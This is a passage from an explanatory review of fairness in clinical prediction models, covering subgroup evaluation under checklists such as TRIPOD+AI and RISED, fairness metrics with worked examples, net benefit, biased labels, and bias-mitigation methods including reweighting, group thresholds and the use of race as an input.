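For atelectasis, the model became much better for Black patients without getting worse for White patients. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation it got worse for everyone. The 96.5% figure is for enlarged hearts, where the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.75 to begin with.

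The researchers repeated the test with a vision transformer, a newer and larger kind of image model. It was already more accurate for both groups, and AEquity made little difference. For four of the nine findings, the recommendation was to keep the natural mix of patients, so nothing changed. The pneumonia score for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784. The widest gap between the groups, about 0.07 for pneumothorax, barely changed, and both groups' scores for it fell slightly.

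The third dataset was a US national health survey of 47,261 people, which the researchers used to predict death. AEquity values differed less between Black and White participants for death within five years than for death within one year, so the researchers switched to the five-year label. They also added more data from Black participants, and the two changes cut the gap in AUC by up to 80%. But they compared the result with a model that predicted death within one year, so some of the improvement may come from predicting a different outcome. A hospital that needs to know who may die this year can't simply switch to a five-year label. It is also puzzling that they added data from Black participants, because White participants had the higher AEquity value (7.0 against 6.6) and the published procedure gives priority to the group with the higher value.

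In all three tests, "collecting" data meant drawing more records from an existing pool, and none of the models went into use. The study is reasonable evidence that a small early sample can reveal a bad label, and that adding the right patients sometimes helps. It gives little reason to expect such large percentages elsewhere.

### When more diverse data help

"Collect more diverse data" is probably the most common advice on bias in healthcare AI, and it is right when the problem is too few examples. Skin disease can look different on dark skin, and a model trained on very few images of dark skin has little chance to learn the difference. Sometimes including a group in proportion to its share of patients still gives too few examples. Locke and colleagues point to men with breast cancer, who are so rare that a developer may have to overrepresent them in the data.

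An unrepresentative dataset doesn't always produce a biased model. Locke and colleagues note that some tools built on such data have worked well in other populations, and they advise developers to test the model first and improve the data if its performance differs between groups. Balancing the data may not remove the difference, as happened with the kidney-injury model built on veterans' records.

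Suitable data may also not exist. A 2023 review of 110 collections of MRI scans, cited in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, found none from low- or middle-income countries. Nazer and colleagues recommend adding public datasets to make the training data more diverse. But if fewer than a quarter of public COVID-19 datasets report sex or ethnicity, a developer often can't tell whether adding one has made the data more or less diverse. An added dataset might also bring hidden problems, like the unlabelled x-rays of children. Developers should read a dataset's documentation before merging it, and leave out any undocumented dataset they can't check another way.

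More data can't correct a label that is wrong in a consistent direction. Random errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but if doctors refer too few patients from one group, the model will only learn that shortfall more precisely from a larger dataset. The developer needs a different label, and Gulamali and colleagues warn that getting a trustworthy one can take a lot of time, money and expert work.

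The same is true of a faulty device, because an oximeter makes the same error on every additional patient with dark skin. When the reading is only an input, a model could partly correct for this by learning that the same reading means something worse in some patients. It would need a sound outcome to learn from, such as death or an arterial blood test, and a record of skin tone. More data from those patients would then help. But many datasets don't record even ethnicity, which is a crude guide to skin tone. If the reading is the label, the model has nothing to correct it against, so someone has to measure those patients again with a better instrument.

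Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that seeking more data from groups with a long history of mistreatment in medicine raises ethical concerns. Asking patients in these groups for more records is hard to justify before checking that the label and the instruments are sound.

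## How do the checklists want performance in subgroups to be judged?

Once developers have built a model, they can compare how well it works in different groups of patients. They have to decide which groups to compare, which measure to use, how many patients each group needs, and how large a gap is too large. Any of these choices can change the result. A gap can disappear if the developers merge two groups or switch measures, or if the groups are so small that chance could explain almost any difference.

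### What the items say

TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, covers fairness in several items. Authors should describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups and say whether they prepared the data and assessed the outcome in the same way across those groups. The central item reads "Report model performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups". Authors should also explain their choice of performance measures and justify the size of the study. Another item covers "any approaches that were used to address model fairness", and authors who used none can say so in one sentence. None of the 13 items in the separate checklist for abstracts mentions subgroups, so a doctor who reads only the abstract may see only the model's average performance.

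None of the 34 questions in PROBAST+AI mentions subgroup results. Assessors judge whether the data are representative, whether the researchers defined and assessed outcomes "in a similar way for all participants", and whether the sample size was "reasonable". Moons and colleagues write that fairness is part of the whole tool, and they explain how in separate guidance. But an assessor who used only the questions could give a good rating to a study that reported only overall figures.

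Wang and colleagues' checklist starts with the choice of patient groups. When they tested it, they chose Black patients and poorer patients because both have higher readmission rates. A later question is "Do validation studies report and address performance differences between groups?" They deliberately don't specify which differences count, because the bias that matters most depends on the setting.

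| | Which groups | Which measure | How much data | Largest tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazer and colleagues | The subgroups that make up the population | Refers readers to a toolkit with many | No figure | No figure |
| Wang and colleagues | Disadvantaged groups of most concern to the user | Left open | No figure | No figure |
| STANDING Together | Groups at risk in this particular use, named before testing | User's choice | No figure; report groups the data cover poorly | No figure |
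| TRIPOD+AI | "Key subgroups", such as sociodemographic ones | Authors' choice, with reasons | Authors justify the study size | No figure |
| PROBAST+AI | Not specified in the questions | Calibration, discrimination and net benefit, as examples | "Reasonable" | No figure |

None of the five checklists sets a minimum number of patients per subgroup or a maximum acceptable gap in performance between subgroups. This is defensible, because the same checklist has to cover both an intensive care alarm and a ten-year risk score. But it also lets developers decide that a gap is small after they have seen it.

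### Which groups to compare

Most lists suggest grouping patients by age, sex, ethnicity and some measure of income or education, because health inequalities are best documented for these characteristics. But a model's performance may differ most between other groups. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-source models for outlining brain tumours on MRI scans from 648 patients. For 569 of these patients, it analysed age, sex, source of the scan, tumour grade, tumour type and extent of surgery together, to separate the effect of each factor from the others. Differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure, while differences between models accounted for only 4% to 22%.

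Accuracy varied far more with tumour type, grade and surgery than with age or sex. In one part of the tumour, it was about one standard deviation lower for patients whose tumour was not a glioblastoma, the most common aggressive type. The largest effect reported for sex was about an eighth of that. A developer who compared only men with women and old with young would have found little difference. The study did not test ethnicity or income, and the six factors it did test together explained at most 28% of the variation in accuracy.

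Ruffle and colleagues also measured inequality without defining groups. They applied statistics such as the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to the spread of accuracy across individual patients. The more accurate models were mostly also the more equal ones. The method helps when nobody knows which groups to look at, but it doesn't show which patients are badly served.

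Clinical groups can also matter, because a model's label may suit some of them less well than others. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care patients in Bern. Part of its label is a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. Neurological patients often receive drugs that keep their pressure up, so the label may not work for them. The team therefore compared the model's performance by reason for admission as well as by age and sex. They could not check ethnicity or socioeconomic status because the dataset contained neither.

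In some countries, developers may be unable to get data on patients' race and ethnicity legally. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that US hospitals routinely record these data, while Danish law prohibits or tightly restricts collecting them. One alternative is "individual fairness", which requires a model to treat similar patients similarly and needs no data on group membership. Someone still has to define "similar", and a poor definition can hide bias.

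### Five ways to compare two groups

In a hypothetical example, a condition affects 20% of the 1,000 patients in group A and 10% of the 1,000 patients in group B. In both groups, the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that 90% of patients without the condition are not flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 | 100 |
| Have it and flagged | 160 | 80 |
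| Do not have it but flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

A fairness metric compares one of these measures between groups. Five are common, and this model passes some and fails others.

| Fairness metric | What has to be equal | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Equal positive rates (statistical parity) | Share of all patients flagged | Fails: 24% and 17% |
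| Equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) | Share of ill patients missed | Passes: 20% in both |
| Equal error rates (equalised odds) | False negative rate and false positive rate | Passes: 20% and 10% in both |
| Equal predictive value (predictive parity) | Share of flagged patients who are ill | Fails: 67% and 47% |
| Calibration within groups | Match between predicted and actual risk, at every level of risk | Needs the risk scores, not just the flags |

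The names of fairness measures are not reliable. Hoche and colleagues define equalised odds as an equal area under the curve (AUC), which isn't the usual definition. Two groups can have the same AUC but different error rates at the cut-off a hospital uses. Chakradeo and colleagues sensibly advise readers to ignore the name and find out what the authors compared.

The model fails on predictive value because there are fewer ill people to find in group B. If *p* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

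positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If sensitivity (*s*) and the false positive rate (*f*) are the same in both groups, the group with the lower prevalence (*p*) always has the lower predictive value, unless *f* is zero. To raise group B's predictive value to 67% and keep its sensitivity at 80%, the model would have to make no more than 40 false alarms in that group, instead of 90. Its false positive rate would then be 4.4% in group B and 10% in group A, so it would no longer have equal error rates. The developer can't reach 67% at the same sensitivity just by raising the cut-off for group B, because the model would then miss more people who are ill.

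Making a model's predictions equally reliable in two groups can also make its error rates differ between them. Paulus and Kent extend their example of 100 patients, 20 of them ill, with a second group in which 30 are ill. For flagged patients to be equally likely to be ill in both groups, and for the same to hold for unflagged patients, the false positive rate has to rise from 20% in the first group to about 39% in the second. They add that, unless it predicts perfectly, a well-calibrated model cannot have the same sensitivity and specificity at a given cut-off in two groups with different outcome rates.

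The conflict became widely known in 2016, when journalists reported that COMPAS, software used in American courts to predict reoffending, gave higher risk scores to Black defendants than to White defendants, even among people who did not reoffend. The developers replied that the scores were similarly well calibrated for both groups. Mathematicians later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect model can meet both standards.

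Failing one fairness metric therefore doesn't show that a developer did anything wrong. If the developer chose the metric after seeing the results, passing it shows little. Chakradeo and colleagues recommend looking for a stated reason for the choice of metric. That reason should be based on how the hospital will use the prediction.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions by whether the patient has an interest in a particular score. When a patient is weighing a drug's benefits against its side effects, both patient and doctor want an accurate estimate. But when a hospital rations places in a care programme, every patient who could benefit wants a high score, and when a score might lead to compulsory admission or a child-abuse inquiry, people want a low one. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness is at issue only when interests conflict like this. When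 interests don't conflict, a model that gives one group inaccurate estimates still harms its members, but Paulus and Kent call this bias, and correcting it takes nothing from anyone else.

Hoche and colleagues advise that false alarms are more acceptable than misses when a serious condition needs immediate treatment. Together with the previous point, this gives a rough guide to which measure to compare first.

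| Use of the prediction | Error to worry about | Compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for an emergency such as sepsis | An ill patient gets no alarm | False negative rate |
| Rationed places in a care programme | A sicker patient loses the place | Illness among patients with the same score |
| Compulsory admission or a child-abuse inquiry | The model flags someone wrongly | False positive rate |
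| Choosing a drug with serious side effects | The estimated risk is too high or too low | Calibration near the risk at which the choice changes |

The guide does not include equal positive rates as a measure of fairness, because a model should flag more people in a group that has more illness. Paulus and Kent call equal positive rates the most common and least rigorous notion of fairness. A difference in rates is still a useful warning sign when there is reason to think that two groups are equally ill.

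One measure may not be enough to judge performance in a subgroup. A Danish fetal medicine specialist who worked with Chakradeo and colleagues described growth charts based on Scandinavian pregnancies. Babies of Southeast Asian descent are often naturally smaller, so the charts can class a healthy baby as too small, which leads to extra scans and worry. They can also class an unusually large baby in this group as normal, and doctors may then miss the mother's diabetes. Comparing only false alarms about small babies would not reveal this second error.

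### How many patients are enough?

Suppose a model detects 40 of 50 ill patients in a group. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 67% to 89%. If it detects 800 of 1,000, the interval is about 77% to 82%. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease, so at a prevalence of 10%, the developer needs 500 members of the group to get 50 ill patients. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, the test data must include 10,000 patients.

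Comparing two groups takes more patients still. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in another. A developer needs about 290 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 in each, the developer would miss the difference about four times in five. The developer could then truthfully report "no significant difference between groups", and many readers would take this to mean the model was fair.

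Moons and colleagues distinguish this problem from bias, because a small sample makes an estimate imprecise, with a wide confidence interval, but not biased. The TRIPOD+AI item on confidence intervals is one of the most useful in any of these lists, since a reader who sees "80% (67% to 89%)" can tell how uncertain the result is. TRIPOD+AI's item on sample size is weaker, because authors only have to show that the study was large enough to answer their research question, which may be about average performance.

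### Combined groups and repeated tests

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a large problem. In this invented example, each cell contains 100 ill patients.

| Sensitivity | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Black patients | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All patients | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model misses three times as many ill Black women as ill White women, but a developer who compared only men with women, and Black patients with White patients, would find no difference. Differences in real data are unlikely to cancel out completely, but partial cancelling is enough to make a gap look harmless. Disadvantages also often add up in the same people, which is why Hoche and colleagues recommend testing combinations of characteristics.

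It is hard to find enough patients to judge performance in small subgroups. Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, of whom 13% are Black, half are women and 20% are over 75, and these characteristics are independent. It would include 130 Black women over 75, and if 10% of them had the disease, only 13 would be ill. A model that detected 10 of the 13 would have a measured sensitivity of 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 92%. To include 50 ill patients from this subgroup, the developer would need a test set of about 38,000, and to include 1,000, about 770,000.

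Most hospitals don't have that many records, but they could pool data with other hospitals or collect results over several years. Statistical models that analyse all the groups together also help, because they can use data from the other groups to make a small group's estimate more precise, although this tends to move an unusual group's estimate towards the average. Ruffle and colleagues used a model of this kind, but it had a separate term for each characteristic and none for combinations, so it would not have detected the pattern in the table above.

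Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a test has a 5% chance of showing a gap when there is none. Across 20 independent tests of a model that performs equally well in every group, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would use a level of 0.25%. But this makes real gaps harder to detect. In the earlier comparison of 80% with 70%, the number of ill patients needed in each group would rise from about 290 to about 550.

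A strict correction for multiple testing is not obviously right for a safety check, because a missed gap may harm patients, while a false alarm usually leads only to another analysis. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to name a few groups in advance, as STANDING Together recommends, and test those properly. The developer can then look through many others, including combinations of groups, and check any gap on new data.

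### How large a gap is too large?

Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limit on the difference in performance between groups. They advise developers to consider whether the difference is statistically significant, how large it is, how many people it affects and how serious the consequences are. They prefer to report absolute differences, because these can be converted into numbers of patients. If a group has 100 cases a year, a sensitivity ten percentage points lower means ten more missed cases. If a group is very small and correcting the model would make it worse for everyone else, they accept leaving the gap, provided the developer documents it and the hospital restricts the model's use.

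Statistical significance is a poor first test when groups are small. If a model detects 24 of 30 ill patients in one group and 18 of 30 in another, the detection rates differ by 20 percentage points, but the difference is not statistically significant. The gap is still a reason to collect more data before using the model in the second group.

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and fixes the limits in advance, using numerical tests for models that are about to go into use. The AUC in the best and worst groups may differ by at most 0.05, and predicted risks in any group may be off by at most 10 percentage points on average. Groups with fewer than 30 patients are excluded. Bellibatlu and colleagues present these figures as starting values for users to adjust, and acknowledge that they are not empirically calibrated.

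Bellibatlu and colleagues' decision rule is better than their numerical limits. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below the limit, and fails only if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive" and the developer needs more data, so a model can't pass on a small sample. On a synthetic dataset, for instance, the gap was 0.059 with an interval of 0.042 to 0.066, so the result was inconclusive. They also correct for multiple testing across their eight pass-or-fail criteria.

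The paper's default figures have several problems, which its own data help to show. The paper tested a model for heart disease on a 2024 US health survey in which 7.5% of people had the condition. A group of 30 would contain two or three cases, far too few to estimate an AUC. The main reported gap of 0.328 included groups of about 14 and 26 people, despite the minimum of 30. Without those groups the gap was 0.221, which still clearly fails the test.

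The calibration limit is too loose for uncommon conditions. In a group where 7.5% of people have heart disease, a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would be off by 7.5 percentage points and would pass.

Comparing the best group with the worst also exaggerates the gap, because chance is likely to raise at least one group's measured score and lower another's. If a model had a true AUC of 0.84 in each of six groups, and each group had 40 ill people and 480 others, the measured gap between best and worst would average about 0.10, twice the limit.

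AUC can also be lower in one group without any fault in the model. In the synthetic dataset, the worst group was people aged 75 and over, and age was the strongest predictor. Age can help a model rank a 40-year-old below an 80-year-old, but it helps much less when everyone is 75 or over. The AUC would probably be lower in that group even if every predicted risk were correct.

Having a limit still seems better than having none. A hospital could set its own before it sees the results, express it in missed cases or needless treatments, and keep the three possible verdicts. It should also set a minimum standard for every group, since a model with sensitivities of 50% and 52% in two groups has only a small gap between them but misses about half the cases in each.

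### Net benefit at the decision threshold

Error rates can differ between groups even when the model estimates every patient's risk correctly. Suppose the model correctly gives each patient a risk of either 30% or 5%, and the hospital flags anyone at 10% or more. Each group has 1,000 patients, but group A has more patients at 30% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 30% risk (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
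| Patients at 5% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| Ill and flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Ill and not flagged | 25 | 40 |
| Not ill but flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 16% |

Group B's sensitivity is 26 points lower because more of its illness occurs among people at low risk. Hoche and colleagues suggest comparing false negative rates when prevalence differs, because prevalence doesn't enter into the calculation. But the false negative rate depends on how risk is spread within each group, which usually differs when prevalence does.

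Net benefit is a measure that takes account of what the hospital is trying to achieve. It counts the ill patients flagged and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty comes from the threshold. A hospital that acts at a risk of 10% is willing to flag nine healthy people to find one who is ill, so each false alarm costs one ninth as much as a detected case is worth. For a threshold *t*,

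net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of patients.

This gives 150 − 350/9, or about 111 per 1,000 patients, in group A and 60 − 140/9, or about 44, in group B. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because more patients in group A are ill. It is more useful to compare each figure with what the hospital could achieve without the model. Flagging everyone would give about 83 in group A and zero in group B, and flagging nobody would give zero in both. The model therefore adds 28 in group A and 44 in group B, so group B gains more from it even though the model's sensitivity is lower there.

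To equalize sensitivity, a hospital would have to flag about 514 of the low-risk patients in group B, chosen at random because the model can't tell them apart. Net benefit in that group would fall from 44 to 16, because most of those patients would get tests or treatment that the hospital considers not worthwhile at their level of risk. The gap in sensitivity still shows that better predictors, which could separate the 40 missed patients from the other low-risk patients, would be especially valuable in group B.

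PROBAST+AI names net benefit as an example of appropriate evaluation, and TRIPOD+AI mentions clinical utility, but neither has an item that specifically requires net benefit for each group. The net benefit calculation assumes that the same threshold suits both groups, which may be wrong if treatment works less well or has worse side effects in one of them. It is poorly suited to cases where the number of places sets the cut-off, such as a care programme with 100 nurses' appointments. It also needs as many patients as any other measure.

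### Equal performance against a biased label

All these measures are calculated as if the label were correct. Suppose the label is a recorded diagnosis, and two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who are ill. Doctors have diagnosed 180 of the ill people in group A but only 120 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of diagnosed patients and 10% of those who are ill but undiagnosed.

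| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 200 |
| Diagnosed | 180 | 120 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 144 | 96 |
| Undiagnosed and flagged | 2 | 8 |
| Sensitivity against the label | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 73% | 52% |

A developer would report perfect equality, although the model missed nearly half of the ill patients in group B. Improving the model could make it look less fair. If a new version flagged half of the undiagnosed patients, it would find 32 more ill people in group B and 8 more in group A. The test would count all 40 as false alarms, and the gap in false positive rates would widen from about 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

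The label therefore needs its own check against a measure of illness that doesn't depend on it. RISED does this by comparing each group's average score with its average clinical need. Bellibatlu and colleagues require that the measure of need play no part in the label, make sense to a clinician and come from outside the data fed to the model. They suggest nurses' ratings of how ill a patient is, triage levels, or deaths recorded in a linked register.

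Their own tests did not meet this standard. They used two measures of need for a diabetes model on 2023 survey data. The model's score had a correlation of 0.37 with recorded diabetes, which is the label itself, and 0.72 with people's ratings of their own health, which were one of the model's inputs. The authors acknowledge this problem and don't use this check to pass or fail a model.

Even death can be a misleading outcome for judging a model. Paulus and Kent describe models that predict death in intensive care, which doctors might use to decide whether further treatment is futile. Some hospitals treat less aggressively or give worse care, and more of their patients die as a result. A model trained on those deaths could be equally accurate for every group and still lead doctors to withdraw treatment earlier from the kinds of patients who had been undertreated.

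## What do they tell developers to change in the model, and does it work?

The best way to close a gap between groups is to fix its cause, for instance by choosing a better label. Developers can also change the model itself, but the checklists give little guidance on how. Wang and colleagues ask, "Does the model algorithmically account for bias?" They also ask whether it leaves out any important features. STANDING Together and TRIPOD+AI recommend that developers report any technique they used to reduce bias, but don't recommend a particular one.

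Nazer and colleagues go further, asking whether developers adopted "de-biasing techniques" and advising them to use these to "maximize the model's prediction accuracy". This is odd, because most of these techniques reduce accuracy somewhat to narrow the gap between groups. If differences remain at validation, they advise developers to "adjust decision thresholds based on the values of sensitive features", which means using different cut-offs for different groups. But they also say that the mathematical techniques are recent and that more research is needed to show whether they work.

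Some techniques require the hospital to know each patient's group whenever it uses the model. Others need this information only during development.

| Technique | What the developer does | Hospital must know the patient's group |
|---|---|---|
| Removing race | Leaves it out of the inputs | No |
| Adding race | Makes it an input | Yes |
| Reweighting | Makes some patients count for more in training | No |
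| Fairness penalty or limit | Makes the training program take account of the gap | No |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model against a second program that guesses the group | No |
| Recalibration by group | Corrects predicted risks separately in each group | Yes |
| Group-specific thresholds | Sets a different cut-off for each group | Yes |

### Reweighting the data

Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 patients. Group A has 800, of whom 200 have a positive label, such as a diagnosis. Group B has 200, of whom 20 are positive. The positive rates are 25% and 10%, and 22% for everyone together. Reweighting removes this link between group and label by giving each patient the weight

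P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The weight for positive patients in group B is 0.2 × 0.22 / 0.02, or 2.2, so the training program counts an error on one of these patients as 2.2 errors.

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 200 | 0.88 | 176 |
| Group A, negative | 600 | 1.04 | 624 |
| Group B, positive | 20 | 2.20 | 44 |
| Group B, negative | 180 | 0.87 | 156 |

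Both groups now have a positive rate of 22%. This is an improvement if about 44 patients in group B are actually ill and doctors missed more than half of them. Even then, it fixes only part of the problem, because the 24 undiagnosed patients are still labeled healthy in the data. If doctors diagnosed only the severe cases, the model will still learn to look for severe disease in group B.

If group B really is healthier, reweighting does harm, because the model will predict about 44 cases where there are only 20, and the hospital may give many people tests or treatment they don't need. The formula is the same in both situations, and the developer can't tell from these records which one applies. To find out, the developer needs a second measure of illness, as when testing a label.

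Reweighting also doesn't make a small group count for more. Group B's weights still add up to 200 out of 1,000. However, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the checklist, say in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* that the method increases the weight of groups with limited data. To give a small group more weight, a developer can use oversampling, which Nazer and colleagues also name. It copies patients from the small group or generates artificial ones that resemble them. But copying 20 patients ten times adds no information about the disease.

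A more drastic option is relabelling, or "massaging", where the developer changes some of the labels. In this example, the developer could record some undiagnosed patients in group B as ill, usually those the model found hardest to classify. Like reweighting, relabelling assumes that the group has too few diagnoses, but it also assumes that the developer can tell which patients should have been diagnosed.

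### Changing how the model learns

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A fairness penalty changes the goal to

error + λ × gap,

where the gap might be the difference in false negative rates and λ is a number the developer picks. Suppose one model has an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.20, and another has an error of 0.33 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.320 and 0.335, so the first model wins. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.400 and 0.355, and the second wins. In effect, λ says how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth, which is hardly a technical question.

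Developers can also set a limit on the gap and find the most accurate model that stays within it. One method, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a model, measures the gap, gives more weight to the patients whose errors contribute to it, and trains again. After many rounds, it makes each prediction with one of the resulting models, picked at random. Two patients with identical records can therefore get different answers, which a doctor might find hard to explain.

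In adversarial training, a second program guesses each patient's group from the model's output, and the model is penalized when the guesses are good. Training continues until the output reveals as little as possible about the group. But if one group really has more illness, accurate predictions reveal something about who belongs to it, so the model has to distort them. A common variant also gives the second program each patient's true outcome. The model is then penalized only for differences between groups among patients with the same outcome, which pushes it towards equal error rates.

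### Adjusting the output

Recalibration by group corrects a model's predicted risks separately for each group, without changing the model itself. If the model gives 100 patients in group B a 10% risk and 15 of them turn out to be ill, the developer changes the 10% to 15%. This can move patients in group B ahead of patients in group A in the queue for a care programme. It doesn't normally change the order within group B, so it can't help an ill patient whom the model ranked below healthy patients in the same group. It also corrects only for errors in predicting the outcome the model was trained on, so it wouldn't have repaired the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicted cost.

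Group-specific thresholds are the simplest technique to apply to a model that a hospital has bought and can't retrain. Nazer and colleagues recommend them, but whether this is good advice depends on why the error rates differ. In the example above, a hospital that wants to treat everyone with a true risk of at least 15% should use a cut-off of 10% for group B's uncorrected scores, which has the same effect as recalibrating them. But if the scores are already well calibrated, different cut-offs mean treating people with the same risk differently. Equalising sensitivity this way can leave a group worse off, as the earlier example of net benefit showed. Developers should therefore check calibration before changing the thresholds.

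Setting a separate threshold for each race can also be impractical, whether or not the law allows it. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues set thresholds only for White and Black patients, because many of the other racial groups in their data were too small. A hospital that adopted these thresholds would have none for patients of any other race.

A study of insurance payments shows that such adjustments can have few drawbacks. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays private plans according to how much it predicts their members will cost. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, used the records of 4.4 million people to test a constraint during training and a correction afterwards. The usual kind of formula already predicted $691 a year more for Black beneficiaries than they cost, but their low costs may reflect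 poor access to care. The researchers therefore estimated what these beneficiaries would have cost with White beneficiaries' access and use, and set a target of raising the prediction by a further $518.

The correction added the missing amount to the prediction for each person in four minority groups and subtracted a constant, which works out at about $68, for each White beneficiary. The constraint changed the payments for particular illnesses and ages, so the finished formula didn't need data on race. Both methods met the targets. The formula had explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and that share fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. One reason for the small loss is that people's costs vary by many thousands of dollars, so changing predictions by a few hundred barely affects the fit. Reitsma and colleagues worked with past records, so nobody knows whether plans would spend the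 extra money on the patients it was meant for.

### Should race be an input?

The evidence review that AHRQ commissioned appeared in December 2023. AHRQ's *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* covers 44 studies of ways to reduce bias and sorts the methods into six kinds. Twenty-four studies removed an input, usually race, nine added an input, and five replaced one. Four used more diverse patients, three changed the statistical method, and two used separate models or thresholds. (Nazer and colleagues give an earlier count for removing race, 15 of 33 studies, probably from the draft that Tipton, Leas and colleagues put out for comment that February.)

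AHRQ found no single best strategy. Removing race may be the most common strategy mainly because 21 of the 44 studies were about kidney function, where a widely used equation adjusted for race.

The argument for removing race is that it is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, so a model that uses it may treat the effects of poverty or bad care as biological, and may encourage doctors to do the same. The argument for keeping race is that leaving it out can make predictions less accurate. For example, if patients in two racial groups of equal size have the same test results, but 10% of the first group and 20% of the second have the disease, a model that doesn't include race will estimate everyone's risk at 15%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

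But suppose 20% of both groups are ill, and doctors have diagnosed only half of the cases in the first group. A model that uses group membership will reproduce this error and predict 10% for that group. A model without this information will predict 15%, which is closer to the truth. As with reweighting, the dispute is therefore partly about facts, because the right choice depends on whether the recorded difference between the groups is real.

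Studies of actual algorithms don't settle whether models should use race or ethnicity. Tipton and colleagues report that the gap between Black and White patients in access to the US kidney transplant waiting list narrowed after new allocation rules, which take ethnicity into account, took effect. A gap among patients waiting for lung transplants also narrowed after the introduction of a new scoring system that doesn't use race. Before the change, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too ill for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards, 14.0% and 13.3% did.

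Leaving race out of a model doesn't guarantee fairness either. Three studies examined illness severity scores that don't use race and that some people had proposed using to ration intensive care in a crisis. The scores overestimated the risk of death for Black patients compared with White patients, so hospitals using them could have wrongly given Black patients lower priority.

AHRQ's summary also says that three of the four algorithms with race or ethnicity as an input reduced or might reduce disparities. The detailed results are less favourable. In the prostate cancer studies, for example, the models had a higher net benefit for White patients at some settings and a slightly higher one for Black patients at others.

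*Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023) found disagreement in the literature over whether to remove race from algorithms. It cites five works that saw a benefit in removing race and three that preferred to include it, with two works in both groups. A later review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, counts both including and excluding characteristics such as race as ways to reduce bias. Five of the studies it reviewed included them, and four excluded them.

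AHRQ suggests that including race in a model can help when developers do it deliberately to correct a known disparity, but can do harm when they use race as a proxy for biology without a clear reason. This advice is sensible, although the evidence for it covers few algorithms and comes mostly from simulations. Cary and colleagues recommend that if race stands in for something a hospital could measure, such as a gene variant or access to transport, the model should use that instead.

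Deleting race from a model often changes little. When Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues removed race and similar characteristics from models of opioid treatment, overall accuracy barely changed and the gaps between groups remained. Other inputs, such as employment status, can carry much of the same information. Among the patients whom their best model wrongly expected to drop out, 84% of Black patients were unemployed, compared with 73% of White patients.

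Developers should look just as closely at inputs that seem unrelated to race. Wang and colleagues' checklist describes a stroke model in which a history of colon cancer screening helped predict strokes. Screening is mostly a sign that someone sees doctors often, and Black and poorer patients tend to have less access to care.

### Why most studies report success

Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022 that had tried to reduce bias in clinical models. Thirty reported that their technique worked, three that it didn't, and two that it had no effect. All the studies used past records, and none tested its model in clinical use.

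The success rate means less than it seems to, because the studies shared no definition of success and no minimum reduction that would count. The reviewers' classification is also open to question. They listed Obermeyer and colleagues as one of two studies with no observable effect, although changing the label in that study removed most of the excess illness among Black patients.

The choice of metric can also nearly guarantee success. Sixteen of the studies compared some version of accuracy between groups, while others compared the share of patients flagged. A technique designed to flag equal shares will usually do well on the second measure, even if it makes the model miss more ill patients in one group.

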